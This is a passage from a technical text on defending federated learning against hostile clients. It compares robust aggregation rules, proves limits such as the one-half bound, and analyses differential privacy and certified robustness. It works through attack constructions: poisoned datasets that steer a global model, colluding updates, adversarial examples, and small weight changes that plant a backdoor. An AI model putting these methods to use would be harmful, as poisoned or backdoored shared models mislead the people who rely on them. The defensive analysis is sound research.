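The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately, while Krum selects one client's entire update. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, each client has two such neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −100 scores over 20,000. Krum therefore returns 1.0, as the median does.

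Krum ignores distant updates to guard against collusion. If the server instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, a second attacker could join the five clients and send −19.2, which would then be the average of all six updates. The server would choose −19.2, because the average minimises the total squared distance. The first attacker's own update would not be chosen, but it would pull the average towards itself and so make the second attacker's update central.

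Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum moves training in roughly the right direction if $2f+2<n$ and the random error in honest gradients is small compared with the gradient itself. The second condition becomes harder to meet near the end of training, when the gradient shrinks. Allouah and colleagues later analysed a slight variant of Krum under their own definition and needed only $n>2f$.

The median and Krum both have a weakness when honest clients split into two groups. Suppose 50 honest clients send −1, another 50 send +1, and one hostile client sends +1. The honest average is 0, but the hostile client makes both the median and Krum return +1. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns about 0.01. This is why, as the hostile share shrinks, the trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero while those of Krum and the median stay above a fixed constant.

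The table below gives the proved bounds for 100 clients. The figures for Krum use a sharper bound from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. The last column gives a minimum that applies to every rule.

| Hostile clients | Trimmed mean, $\kappa$ at most | Median, $\kappa$ at most | Krum, $\kappa$ at most | Any rule, $\kappa$ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
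| 10 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 36 | 36 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| 49 | 3,749 | 2,601 | 149 | 24.5 |

The guarantees weaken long before half the clients are hostile. Increasing the number of hostile clients from 10 to 40 multiplies the trimmed mean's bound by more than 40.

The table does not always show which rule is best, because an upper bound may lie well above the true coefficient. Bareilles and colleagues point out that bounds once described as tight were loose. With 10 hostile clients, the trimmed mean is better than Krum, because its upper bound of 0.84 is below their lower bound of 1.2 for Krum. With 40, Krum's coefficient lies between 4.5 and 17.5 and the trimmed mean's between 2 and 36, so either could be better.

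Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. Bareilles and colleagues first proved it robust. If MultiKrum averages the 90 best of 100 updates and 10 clients are hostile, its coefficient lies between 0.5 and 2.6.

Processing the updates before applying a robust rule can also help. Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, including itself. If the rule alone has a coefficient of $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$. With one hostile client in 100, the median's bound falls from 4.1 to 0.41. With ten, it rises from 5.1 to 5.4, so the proof no longer shows a benefit.

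### What no aggregation rule can do

No rule is robust once half the clients may be hostile. Suppose $f=2$ of four clients may be hostile, and two clients send 0 while the other two send 1. If the clients sending 0 are honest, they agree exactly, so the rule must return 0. By the same argument, it must return 1 if the clients sending 1 are honest. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so no rule can meet both requirements.

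A similar argument gives the minimum in the last column of the table. Suppose four of five clients send 0 and one sends 1, with $f=1$. The four zeros might be the honest group, so the rule must return 0. But the honest group might also be the 1 and three of the zeros. That group has average 1/4 and variance 3/16, so the squared error is 1/16, one third of the variance. In general, $\kappa$ cannot be lower than $f/(n-2f)$.

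These proofs concern rules that use only the $n$ updates. They do not apply if the server has other evidence about who is honest, such as a trusted dataset on which to test each update. Without such evidence, a better statistical method cannot overcome the limit.

Even when fewer than half the clients are hostile, differences between honest clients cause an error that more training does not remove. Suppose at most two of ten hospitals are hostile. Eight send updates that favour a parameter value of 0, and the other two, both children's hospitals, send updates that favour 1. If the children's hospitals invented their data, the honest average is 0. If they are honest and two of the other eight are hostile but copy the majority, the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same updates either way, however many rounds it runs. Choosing 0.125 gives an error of 0.125 in both cases, and any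 other choice does worse in one of them.

Allouah and colleagues turned this into a bound on training. Let $\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}$ be the honest clients' average loss, and let $G^2$ limit the variance of their gradients at any setting of the model. If each honest client sends one exact gradient per round and the server uses an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, then after $T$ rounds the chosen model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

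$$\|\nabla \mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\big(\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta_0)-\mathcal L^*\big)}{T}$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\mathcal L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. As $T$ grows, the second term shrinks to zero and the first remains. No algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of $(f/n)G^2$. The trimmed mean matches that order as long as $f$ stays a fixed proportion below $n/2$, but the constants matter. With 10 hostile clients in 100, $4\kappa G^2$ is about $3.4G^2$, which is a weak guarantee if the hospitals' patients differ greatly.

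The theorem also does not show that a robust defence is sufficient in the sense defined earlier. It bounds the size of a gradient, and there is no general way to convert that bound into percentage points of accuracy. A model with a small gradient can still contain a backdoor. The theorem is most informative about general degradation.

### Turning a gradient attack into poisoned data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one important setting, an attacker who can change only clients' data can steer training to the same outcomes as a Byzantine attacker. The Byzantine model is therefore not excessive in that setting, even if clients run approved software.

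The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model $\theta_n$ and all users share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal L_n(\theta_n,\mathcal D_n) + \sum_n \mathcal R(\rho,\theta_n)$$

The first sum measures how well each local model fits its user's data $\mathcal D_n$. The second penalises distance between the local models and the global one, for example with $\mathcal R = \lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2$. Each user sends the server the gradient of its penalty with respect to $\rho$. An attacker may send a false gradient, but the server ignores gradients that no local model could have produced.

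The theorem relies on four main assumptions:

- Each user's loss is convex. Roughly, it is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The server uses a constant learning rate.
- The false gradients settle down to a limit as training continues.
- A user who supplies enough data generated by some preferred model will get a local model as close to it as desired, with high probability, whatever data the others hold. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning and prove it for linear and logistic regression.

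Under these assumptions, an attacker can use false gradients to drive the global model to a chosen target if and only if some poisoned dataset brings the model as close to that target as desired.

The attacker first computes the gradient it would send once the global model has settled at the target. It then finds a fixed local model that would produce this gradient if the client followed the protocol. With the squared penalty, this model is $\theta^\dagger - g^\infty/(2\lambda)$, where $\theta^\dagger$ is the target and $g^\infty$ is the final gradient. Finally, the attacker generates enough data labelled by that model for training to learn it. The client's software then sends almost the required gradient while running correctly.

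For example, suppose the data of four honest users imply a parameter of 4, and an attacker wants the global value to be 5. Let $\lambda=1$. At 5, each honest user's gradient is $2(5-4)=2$, for a total of 8. To cancel this, the attacker's gradient must be −8, so its local model must be $5+8/2=9$. It can get this model by submitting data in which every answer is nine times the question. Given enough data from everyone, the global model settles at the average of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, which is 5.

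An attacker can succeed with very little data. In linear regression, a single invented example is enough, although its size grows with the number of users, so a check for outliers could catch it. Farhadkhani and colleagues also attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained with ten honest users, who held 60,000 images in total. With 2,000 poisoned images, the attacker made the model classify 0 as 1, 1 as 2, and so on. These images contained pixel values outside the normal range, and the attack also worked with values inside it but required many more images.

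In this setting, an attacker who can only poison data is no weaker than one who can manipulate gradients. Proving that every client ran the right software therefore does not shrink the set of global models an attacker can reach. Testing a defence only against simple label changes is not enough, because the attacker can start from the strongest gradient attack and construct a dataset that has the same effect. The impossibility results also apply to data poisoning, including the limit at one half. Restricting the data could help, for example by limiting how many records each client may contribute, because the theorem assumes the attacker can supply as many as it needs.

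Deep neural networks generally fall outside the theorem, except when training adjusts only the last layer. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whether the idea still works on deep networks. Their attacker chooses a harmful gradient, searches for images that produce a similar one, and repeats the search at every training step. In some settings, poisoning 1% of the data reduced an image classifier to guessing. Overall, poisoned data were still less effective than false gradients. A small colour image has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so many gradients have no matching image. The experiment also let the attacker choose new poisoned images at every step, whereas most data poisoning has to be in place before training begins.

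A later proof compared the two attackers when the server uses robust aggregation. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, measured how far the final model's average loss on the honest clients' data distributions lies above the best possible. If $f$ clients have poisoned data, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an error below the order of

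$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean, combined with momentum (a running average of each client's gradients), achieves the same order against $f$ Byzantine clients. The proof requires a smooth loss that satisfies a condition weaker than strong convexity, and a hostile share clearly below one half. Under those conditions, preparing for Byzantine clients costs nothing in the order of the worst-case error, even if the real attacker can only poison data.

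The same paper covers a federation in which every client also has some bad records. If $b$ of each client's $m$ records are corrupt, the error grows by a term of order $(b/m)(\sigma^2/\mu)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of gradients within a client's own data. When clients differ greatly, poisoning all the data of 10% of clients can therefore do more damage than poisoning 10% of the records at every client.

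### Where Byzantine clients do more harm

A model's generalisation error is the difference between its average loss on new data and its average loss on its training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proves that Byzantine clients can make this error grow faster than poisoned data can.

Uniform stability measures how much the loss on any test example can change when one honest training record changes. If a single record makes a large difference, the model may have learned an accident of its training set. The maximum change is an upper bound on the expected generalisation error.

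Their server uses a rule called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best with one another. Let $C$ limit the size of any gradient computed from data, $\gamma$ be the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps and $m$ the number of records per client. For smooth convex losses, the instability under data poisoning is at most

$$2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right)$$

and some cases reach that order. Under Byzantine attack, when at least a third of the clients are hostile, the instability can be at least of the order of

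$$\gamma C^2T\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

With 5 hostile clients out of 15, the terms that depend on $f$ are 0.5 for poisoned data and 1 for Byzantine clients. With 7, they are 0.875 and 2.65. These figures omit constant factors, but the gap between them widens as the hostile share approaches one half.

An example with three clients shows how a Byzantine client can exploit a change to a single record. Let $C=1$, and let the two honest clients send +1 and −1. The Byzantine client sends +2. SMEA averages the two closest values, +1 and +2, and returns 1.5 at every step. Now change one record at the first honest client, so that its update falls slightly below +1. The Byzantine client notices and starts sending 1,000. SMEA discards that value and averages the two honest ones, which gives almost 0, so changing one record has shifted its output by about 1.5 at every step of training.

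A client with poisoned data cannot produce gradients larger than 1, and it cannot wait to see which honest records are present, because it must fix its dataset before training. Poisoned data can still cause instability, because a small change in an honest update may alter which clients SMEA selects, but each swap moves the average by a limited amount.

Boudou and colleagues also constructed a case in which generalisation error is exactly proportional to instability, which shows that the gap affects performance on new data. When between a third and a half of clients are hostile, some Byzantine attack produces a generalisation error larger than that of any data poisoning attack by a factor of the order of

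$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}}$$

This equals 2 when a third of the clients are hostile. An attacker would need a great many phones to reach that share, but only two hospitals in a group of six. Below a third, Boudou and colleagues have no matching lower bound, and it is still unknown whether the gap at low shares is more than a constant factor. In their simulation with 15 clients, the Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst poisoning attack for every number of hostile clients from 1 to 7.

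These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because they address a different question. The 2022 theorem covers which final models an attacker can reach, and the 2024 proof covers the loss that training is meant to minimise. Boudou and colleagues study how strongly the result of training depends on which records are in the training set. They also give each client a fixed training set, which the model can overfit, whereas in the 2024 proof honest clients can draw fresh data at every step.

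The order in which the parties choose their data explains much of the remaining difference. In the 2022 theorem, the honest datasets are chosen first, and the attacker may design its poison to suit them. In the stability analysis, the poison must stay the same when an honest record changes, so the attacker has to choose a single poisoned dataset, even though a different one might suit each version of the honest data. A Byzantine client can choose what to do after seeing what the honest clients do.

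Boudou and colleagues suggest checking clients' computations with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client show that its update came from a dataset it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. Such proofs would limit a Byzantine client to poisoning its data, and so reduce the worst-case generalisation error. But a client could still commit to poisoned data, which may be all an attacker needs to produce a particular final model, so the server would also need robust aggregation.

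## What differential privacy guarantees against poisoned data

Robust aggregation limits hostile updates by comparing them with the others. Differential privacy (DP) limits every contribution equally, so it does not require identifying the hostile ones. DP is designed to hide whether a record was in the training data, which is possible only if no single record, poisoned or not, has much effect on the result.

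Suppose training satisfies DP with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, and clean data lead to a harmful model in 1% of training runs. If an attacker poisons one record, at most 1.11% of runs produce a harmful model, whatever poisoned record the attacker chooses. This holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and all the other records, as long as it cannot predict the random noise.

### From one poisoned record to many

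Poisoning $k$ records amounts to making $k$ single changes in turn. With $\delta = 0$, which is called pure DP, each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. If $D$ is the clean dataset and $\tilde D$ the poisoned one, then

$$\Pr[M(\tilde D)\in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S]$$

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on the attacker's success. They give each model a cost $C \ge 0$ that measures how far it is from what the attacker wants, such as its squared distance from a target model. The attacker tries to minimise the expected cost $J$, which equals the sum, over all thresholds $a$, of the probability that the cost exceeds $a$:

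$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(D)) > a]\,da$$

The group bound also works in reverse, so poisoning $k$ records can divide each of these probabilities by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Therefore

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten poisoned records cannot reduce the expected cost below 37% of its clean value, and fifty cannot reduce it below 0.7%. Reducing it to a tenth of its clean value takes at least 24 records.

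If the attacker only wants the model to make mistakes, the same argument shows that $k$ poisoned records can multiply the expected error rate by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose the undefended model is 90% accurate, private training lowers that to 88%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The error rate then starts at 12% and may rise to 15%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two poisoned records can raise it to at most 14.7%, but the limit for three is 16.2%. The defence is therefore provably sufficient, as defined earlier, against two poisoned records. If a privacy guarantee covers only adding or removing a record, replacing one counts as two changes.

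### Where the group bound runs out

DP-SGD has a positive $\delta$, which grows quickly with the size of the group. For two records, applying the definition twice gives

$$\Pr[M(\tilde D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D)\in S]+\delta\big)+\delta$$

so the allowance is now $(1+e^\varepsilon)\delta$. For $k$ records it is a sum of $k$ terms, the largest of which is $e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. The standard conversion replaces every term with the largest and gets $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) uses the exact sum, $\delta(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^\varepsilon-1)$. The table applies both to $\varepsilon = 1.7$ and $\delta = 0.00001$.

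| Poisoned records | Multiplier $e^{k\varepsilon}$ | Allowance, standard conversion | Allowance, exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| 4 | 898 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 26,903 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 147,267 | 1.88 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 806,130 | 11.8 | 1.80 |

Once the allowance exceeds 1, the bound rules nothing out, since no probability can be higher than 1. That happens at seven records under the standard conversion and at eight under the exact sum. Ma and colleagues' lower bound on the attacker's cost also reaches zero after a finite number of records when $\delta$ is positive, but it never reaches zero under pure DP.

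The multiplier makes the guarantee weak well before that. According to a formula in *PrivCert* (2026), a single record at $\varepsilon = 1.7$ can shift the probability of an outcome by up to 69 percentage points, for instance from 15% to 85%. With six records, the bound limits only outcomes that clean training would produce in fewer than about one in 29,000 runs.

Part of this weakness comes from summarising an algorithm's privacy in two numbers. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes privacy by how hard it is to tell two datasets apart from the output, and proves that a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ cannot fully describe privacy for groups. For an algorithm that adds normally distributed noise, one number $\mu$ is enough. Telling whether a record was present is no easier than telling a normal distribution centred on 0 from one centred on $\mu$. For a group of $K$ records,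 $\mu$ becomes $K\mu$, as *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes.

A single release with Gaussian noise that just meets $\varepsilon = 1.7$ at $\delta = 0.00001$ has a $\mu$ of about 0.43. Poisoning one record can then raise an outcome's probability from 1% to about 3%, and poisoning seven can raise it to 76%. The bound from $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone allows 5.5% with one record and any probability with seven. The $\mu$ bound reaches 98% at ten records, so at this level of privacy it remains useful for only a few more poisoned records than the looser bound.

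DP-SGD needs its own calculation because it draws random batches. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) computes the best $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, separately for each mix of added and removed records. It also corrects an earlier DP-SGD certificate whose group analysis ignored that more poisoned records can move each training step further.

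### Protecting records or participants

A hostile client controls all of its own records, so defending against it requires protection per participant. Under a record-level guarantee, the $\varepsilon$ for a hospital with 5,000 records is 5,000 times the $\varepsilon$ for one record. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 per record would allow that hospital to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e^5$, or about 148.

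The guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. In record-level schemes for federated learning, clients usually run DP-SGD themselves. A client that sends the server a manipulated update can skip both the clipping and the noise, so the record-level guarantee limits data poisoning but not model poisoning. With participant-level protection, the server does the clipping and adds the noise, so the guarantee holds whatever the client sends, as long as the server is honest.

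Participant-level protection implies record-level protection with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Deriving participant-level protection from record-level protection requires the group bound and a cap on how many records each client may contribute. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* warns that such caps introduce bias.

Several hostile participants still count as a group, as do several accounts run by one person. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.994$, the lowest value among Google's keyboard models, ten hostile phones would raise the multiplier to about 20,700.

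### Certified predictions in federated learning

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the group bound to certify individual predictions, which means proving that a given number of hostile users cannot change the answer to a particular input. The method trains many models, each with fresh noise, averages the confidence they give each class, and predicts the class with the highest average.

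Let $F_A$ be the average confidence in the top class and $F_B$ that in the runner-up. If $\delta$ is negligible, $k$ hostile users can at most divide the first by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply the second by the same factor. The top class therefore stays ahead as long as $F_A/F_B > e^{2k\varepsilon}$. Including $\delta$, the prediction is safe against every $k$ below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}$$

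Xie and colleagues tested their method on handwritten 0s and 1s divided among 200 users, with $\delta = 0.0029$. At $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$, confidences of 0.95 in one class and 0.05 in the other give $K \approx 2.3$, which certifies the prediction against two hostile users. Complete confidence in one class would raise $K$ only to 4.5. They certified some predictions against about four users, or 2% of the federation, which is close to the most this formula allows. The model was 97% accurate without attackers, but this is not the share of its predictions that were safe against four.

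Stronger privacy raises the number of attackers a certificate covers only up to a point. A smaller $\varepsilon$ tightens the group bound, but the extra noise makes the models less confident and narrows the gap between $F_A$ and $F_B$. Certificates covered the most attackers at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and about 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. They covered fewer when users' data differed more. The lower bound on the attacker's expected cost, by contrast, always rose with stronger privacy.

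Xie and colleagues also compared the two levels of protection on digits, at $\varepsilon \approx 0.4$. Participant-level DP certified predictions against about five hostile users holding roughly 1,250 records in total. Record-level DP certified them against about 12 poisoned records, and only if the attackers followed the privacy protocol. The comparison is approximate because the record-level test had 10 users and the participant-level test had 200, but 12 records are a small fraction of the average hostile user's data in the participant-level test.

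The certificates apply to the average of many models, but a deployed system normally has one. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the average confidences. Each model uses the private data again, so under simple accounting, 1,000 models with $\varepsilon = 0.63$ have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 630. Training fewer models lowers the combined $\varepsilon$ but also reduces statistical confidence. For the images of aeroplanes and birds, certifying against four users with 80% confidence required a total $\varepsilon$ of 10.15.

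### When clients add the noise

Participant-level certificates of this kind require a server that clients trust with their raw updates. If they do not trust it, each client must add noise to its update before sending it, and that noise interferes with robust aggregation. For example, a hostile value of 2.3 stands out among honest values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, but not after noise has turned the honest values into −0.3, 0.6, 1.3 and 2.4. Under the earlier error bound for the trimmed mean, raising the honest variance from 0.005 to 1 raises the largest possible error from 0.115 to 1.63.

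Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that some cost of this kind is unavoidable. In their setting, up to $f$ of $n$ clients are hostile, with $f < n/2$, and the others hold $m$ records each. The server is honest but curious, so everything an honest client sends must satisfy record-level DP. Let $d$ be the number of parameters, and let $G$ limit the differences between honest gradients, as before. No algorithm can then guarantee a training loss closer to the minimum than the order of

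$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right)$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Inside the brackets, the first term is the cost of privacy when every client is honest, and the last is the cost of robustness without privacy. The middle term appears only when the algorithm must provide both. Its proof requires $\varepsilon$ below 1, and the proof of the first term requires a much smaller $\varepsilon$ when there are many clients.

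The middle term's size relative to the first depends on the aggregation rule. In the lower bound, it is $f/d$ times the first term, which is negligible with ten hostile clients and a million parameters. Allouah and colleagues matched this bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for smooth, strongly convex losses by using SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best. With the median, the middle term in the guarantee is $d$ times larger, which makes it ten times the first term in this example. Independent noise adds variance to every parameter, and the median's error can grow with the total variance across parameters. SMEA's error depends only on the variance in the direction where it is largest, but SMEA has to examine every group of $n-f$ clients, or about 17 trillion groups when ten of 100 clients are hostile.

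Whether privacy and robustness conflict depends on whom the clients trust. Allouah and colleagues cite proofs that the two help each other when the server is trusted. They also cite a result that, in simpler estimation problems, privacy and robustness add error separately if attackers corrupt only their data and still add noise honestly. Attackers who can send anything don't have to add that noise honestly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that record-level noise added by clients can make hostile updates harder for existing defences to detect, so engineers cannot assume that adding differential privacy makes a federation more robust.

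### Results that soften the trade-off

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents a method that loses less accuracy to privacy noise without trusting the server. Each pair of clients uses a shared random seed to generate noise. Like the masks in secure aggregation, this noise hides individual updates but mostly cancels in the total. It may not cancel when one of the pair is hostile, so the benefit shrinks as the number of hostile clients, $f$, grows.

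Ignoring differences between clients, this method's error is of order $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ for participant-level DP in large models. Independent client noise gives $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ even without attackers, and a trusted server gives $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$. With five hostile clients in 100, the new method's error is therefore about 6% of the error with independent noise and six times the error with a trusted server, apart from constants. The result also depends on a new robust rule that has nearly the same guarantee as SMEA and is practical to compute. The method's experiments used $\varepsilon$ between 26 and 40, which is far too high for the group bound to guarantee anything.

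*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that does not need a fixed limit on the size of honest gradients. Earlier proofs, including the trilemma paper's guarantee for its algorithm, assume such a limit, but this assumption fails even for a simple quadratic loss. The new algorithm's error still grows as privacy becomes stronger.

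The trilemma concerns training loss, but performance on new data can behave differently. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, found that a little client noise can increase the gap between the two, while a lot of noise reduces it. In the earlier three-client example, the Byzantine client did harm by noticing that one honest record had changed and switching tactics, and enough noise hides that change from it. This does not remove the trilemma, because total error also includes the training loss, which the noise still increases.

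### Inputs altered after training

None of these bounds covers inputs altered after training. They compare models trained on clean data with models trained on poisoned data, and an inference-time attacker does not change the training data. For that attacker $k = 0$, so the group bound guarantees only that the distribution of trained models stays the same. It does not limit how much a trained model's output can change when someone alters a few pixels of an X-ray.

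The guarantee covers backdoor attacks only in part. If a certificate covers an X-ray that carries the attacker's mark, poisoning cannot change the model's prediction for that marked image. But the certificate does not guarantee the same prediction for the marked and unmarked images, because the mark might change the prediction even of a model trained on clean data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* covers both the poisoning and the mark by adding separate noise to the input at inference and combining the resulting guarantee with the one from training.

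## Proofs about attackers who act at inference

To certify a finished model against altered inputs, a proof has to limit how far the model's answers can change when its inputs do. Let $f_\theta$ be the model, $y$ the correct label of an input $x$, and $\mathcal S$ the set of permitted changes. The worst-case error rate, or robust risk, is

$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1\{f_\theta(x+r)\neq y\}\Big]$$

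where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. An input counts as an error if even one permitted change fools the model. With the 10% error rate and 5-point tolerance used earlier, the robust risk may be at most 15%.

The maximum is inside the average because an attacker at inference sees each input before choosing how to change it. A training-time attacker must choose its poison before knowing which X-rays will arrive.

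An attacker who can choose how to change each input value can do much more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the 3,072 values of a small colour image, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255. Changes of that size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by about 0.017. If the attacker matches every sign to the weight, the score shifts by 0.96, about 55 times as much. No permitted change can shift it further, so the attacker provably cannot change the classification of any image whose score is more than 0.96 from the decision threshold. Deep networks have no such simple formula. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can find harmful changes to their inputs, but when it finds none, harmful changes may still exist.

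### Why taking part in training helps

The attacker needs to know the weights to match their signs. A company that trains a model alone can keep them secret, but in federated learning the server sends them to every participant. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, this increases the need for defences against white-box attacks, which often reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained image classifiers to zero. A participant can also test attacks on its own copy, so the operator sees no suspicious queries.

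The attacker's copy may differ from the victim's model, for instance if each client adapts the shared model to its own data. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies how well an attack transfers in this case. It analyses FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises clients for moving away from the shared model.

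Let $w_A$ be the attacker's parameters and $w_V$ the victim's. If the loss changes by at most $\iota$ per unit of distance between parameters, the two models' losses on the same adversarial example differ by at most $\iota\|w_A-w_V\|$. Both clients start each round from the same shared model, so they can only drift apart during their local steps. After $s$ steps, the derivation gives

$$\|w_A-w_V\| \le \eta\, D\, G\sum_{l=0}^{s-1} b^{\,l}, \qquad b = 1+\eta(\gamma-\mu)$$

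Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $D$ measures how much the clients' mixes of classes differ, $G$ is the largest gradient, $\gamma$ limits how quickly gradients change, and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. The proof assumes that images of the same class come from the same distribution at both clients. A stronger penalty keeps the models closer together, so one client's adversarial examples are more likely to work on another's model.

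Suppose an adversarial example has a loss of 3.0 on the attacker's model, and the bound allows a difference of 0.5. The victim's loss is then at least 2.5, so its model gives the correct class a probability of at most 8.2%. With ten classes, some other class must have at least 10%, so the attack is certain to succeed.

The bound cannot guarantee that an attack will fail, because two distant models may still make the same mistake. Differences between clients provided no useful protection in experiments on two image datasets. Even when clients held very different mixes of classes, undefended models that were 76% to 98% accurate on clean images fell below 1% accuracy under transferred attacks.

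### Turning a change of input into a change of weights

Vulnerability to adversarial examples is also linked to attacks during training. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved that, under conditions they describe as mild, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples also has backdoored versions nearby.

The idea is easiest to see in a single linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Adding $d$ to the input adds $Wd$ to the output. Someone who can change the weights but not the input can get the same output at $x$ by using

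$$W' = W + \frac{W d\,x^{\top}}{|x|^2}$$

because $x^\top x = |x|^2$ and so $W'x = Wx + Wd$. The added matrix has rank one, which here means that it responds only to the part of an input that lies along $x$. Its size is $|Wd|/|x|$, which is at most $|W||d|/|x|$. A small change to a large input therefore corresponds to an even smaller change to the weights.

For example, suppose the weights are $(1,-1)$ and a positive score means pneumonia. A scan with measurements $(4,3)$ scores 1. An inference-time attacker who adds $(-1,1)$ turns the scan into $(3,4)$, which scores −1. A train-time attacker can instead move the weights by only 0.4, to $(0.68,-1.24)$, so that the original scan scores −1.

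This change also affects other patients' scores. A healthy patient with measurements $(2,5)$ scored −3 before and now scores −4.84. To keep that score at −3, the attacker can use the weights $(0.286,-0.714)$, which give −1 for the target scan and −3 for the healthy patient's. This requires moving the weights by 0.77. If the attacker instead had to preserve the score of a scan at $(4.1,3)$, which is almost identical to the target, the weights would have to move by about 34.

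Wang and colleagues extended this construction to a network with many layers and many inputs. They assume fully connected layers with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and weight matrices of size at most 1. The attacker alters a single layer, which must keep its old output for every clean input and, for every backdoor input, produce the output it used to give for the adversarial version of that input. The later layers stay the same, so they turn that output into the answer the attacker wants.

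If the attacker wants $q$ backdoor inputs, and each has an adversarial example of size less than $\varepsilon$, the altered layer $W'$ can satisfy

$$\|W'-W\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt q}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of inputs to that layer. It is close to zero when one of these inputs is almost a linear combination of the others. The proof also gives a lower bound on the change, which grows as a backdoor input approaches a clean one. In the example with near-identical scans, the change must be at least 20. This gives attackers a reason to choose rare inputs, which Wang and colleagues call edge cases and later tested in experiments.

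### How much the theorem proves

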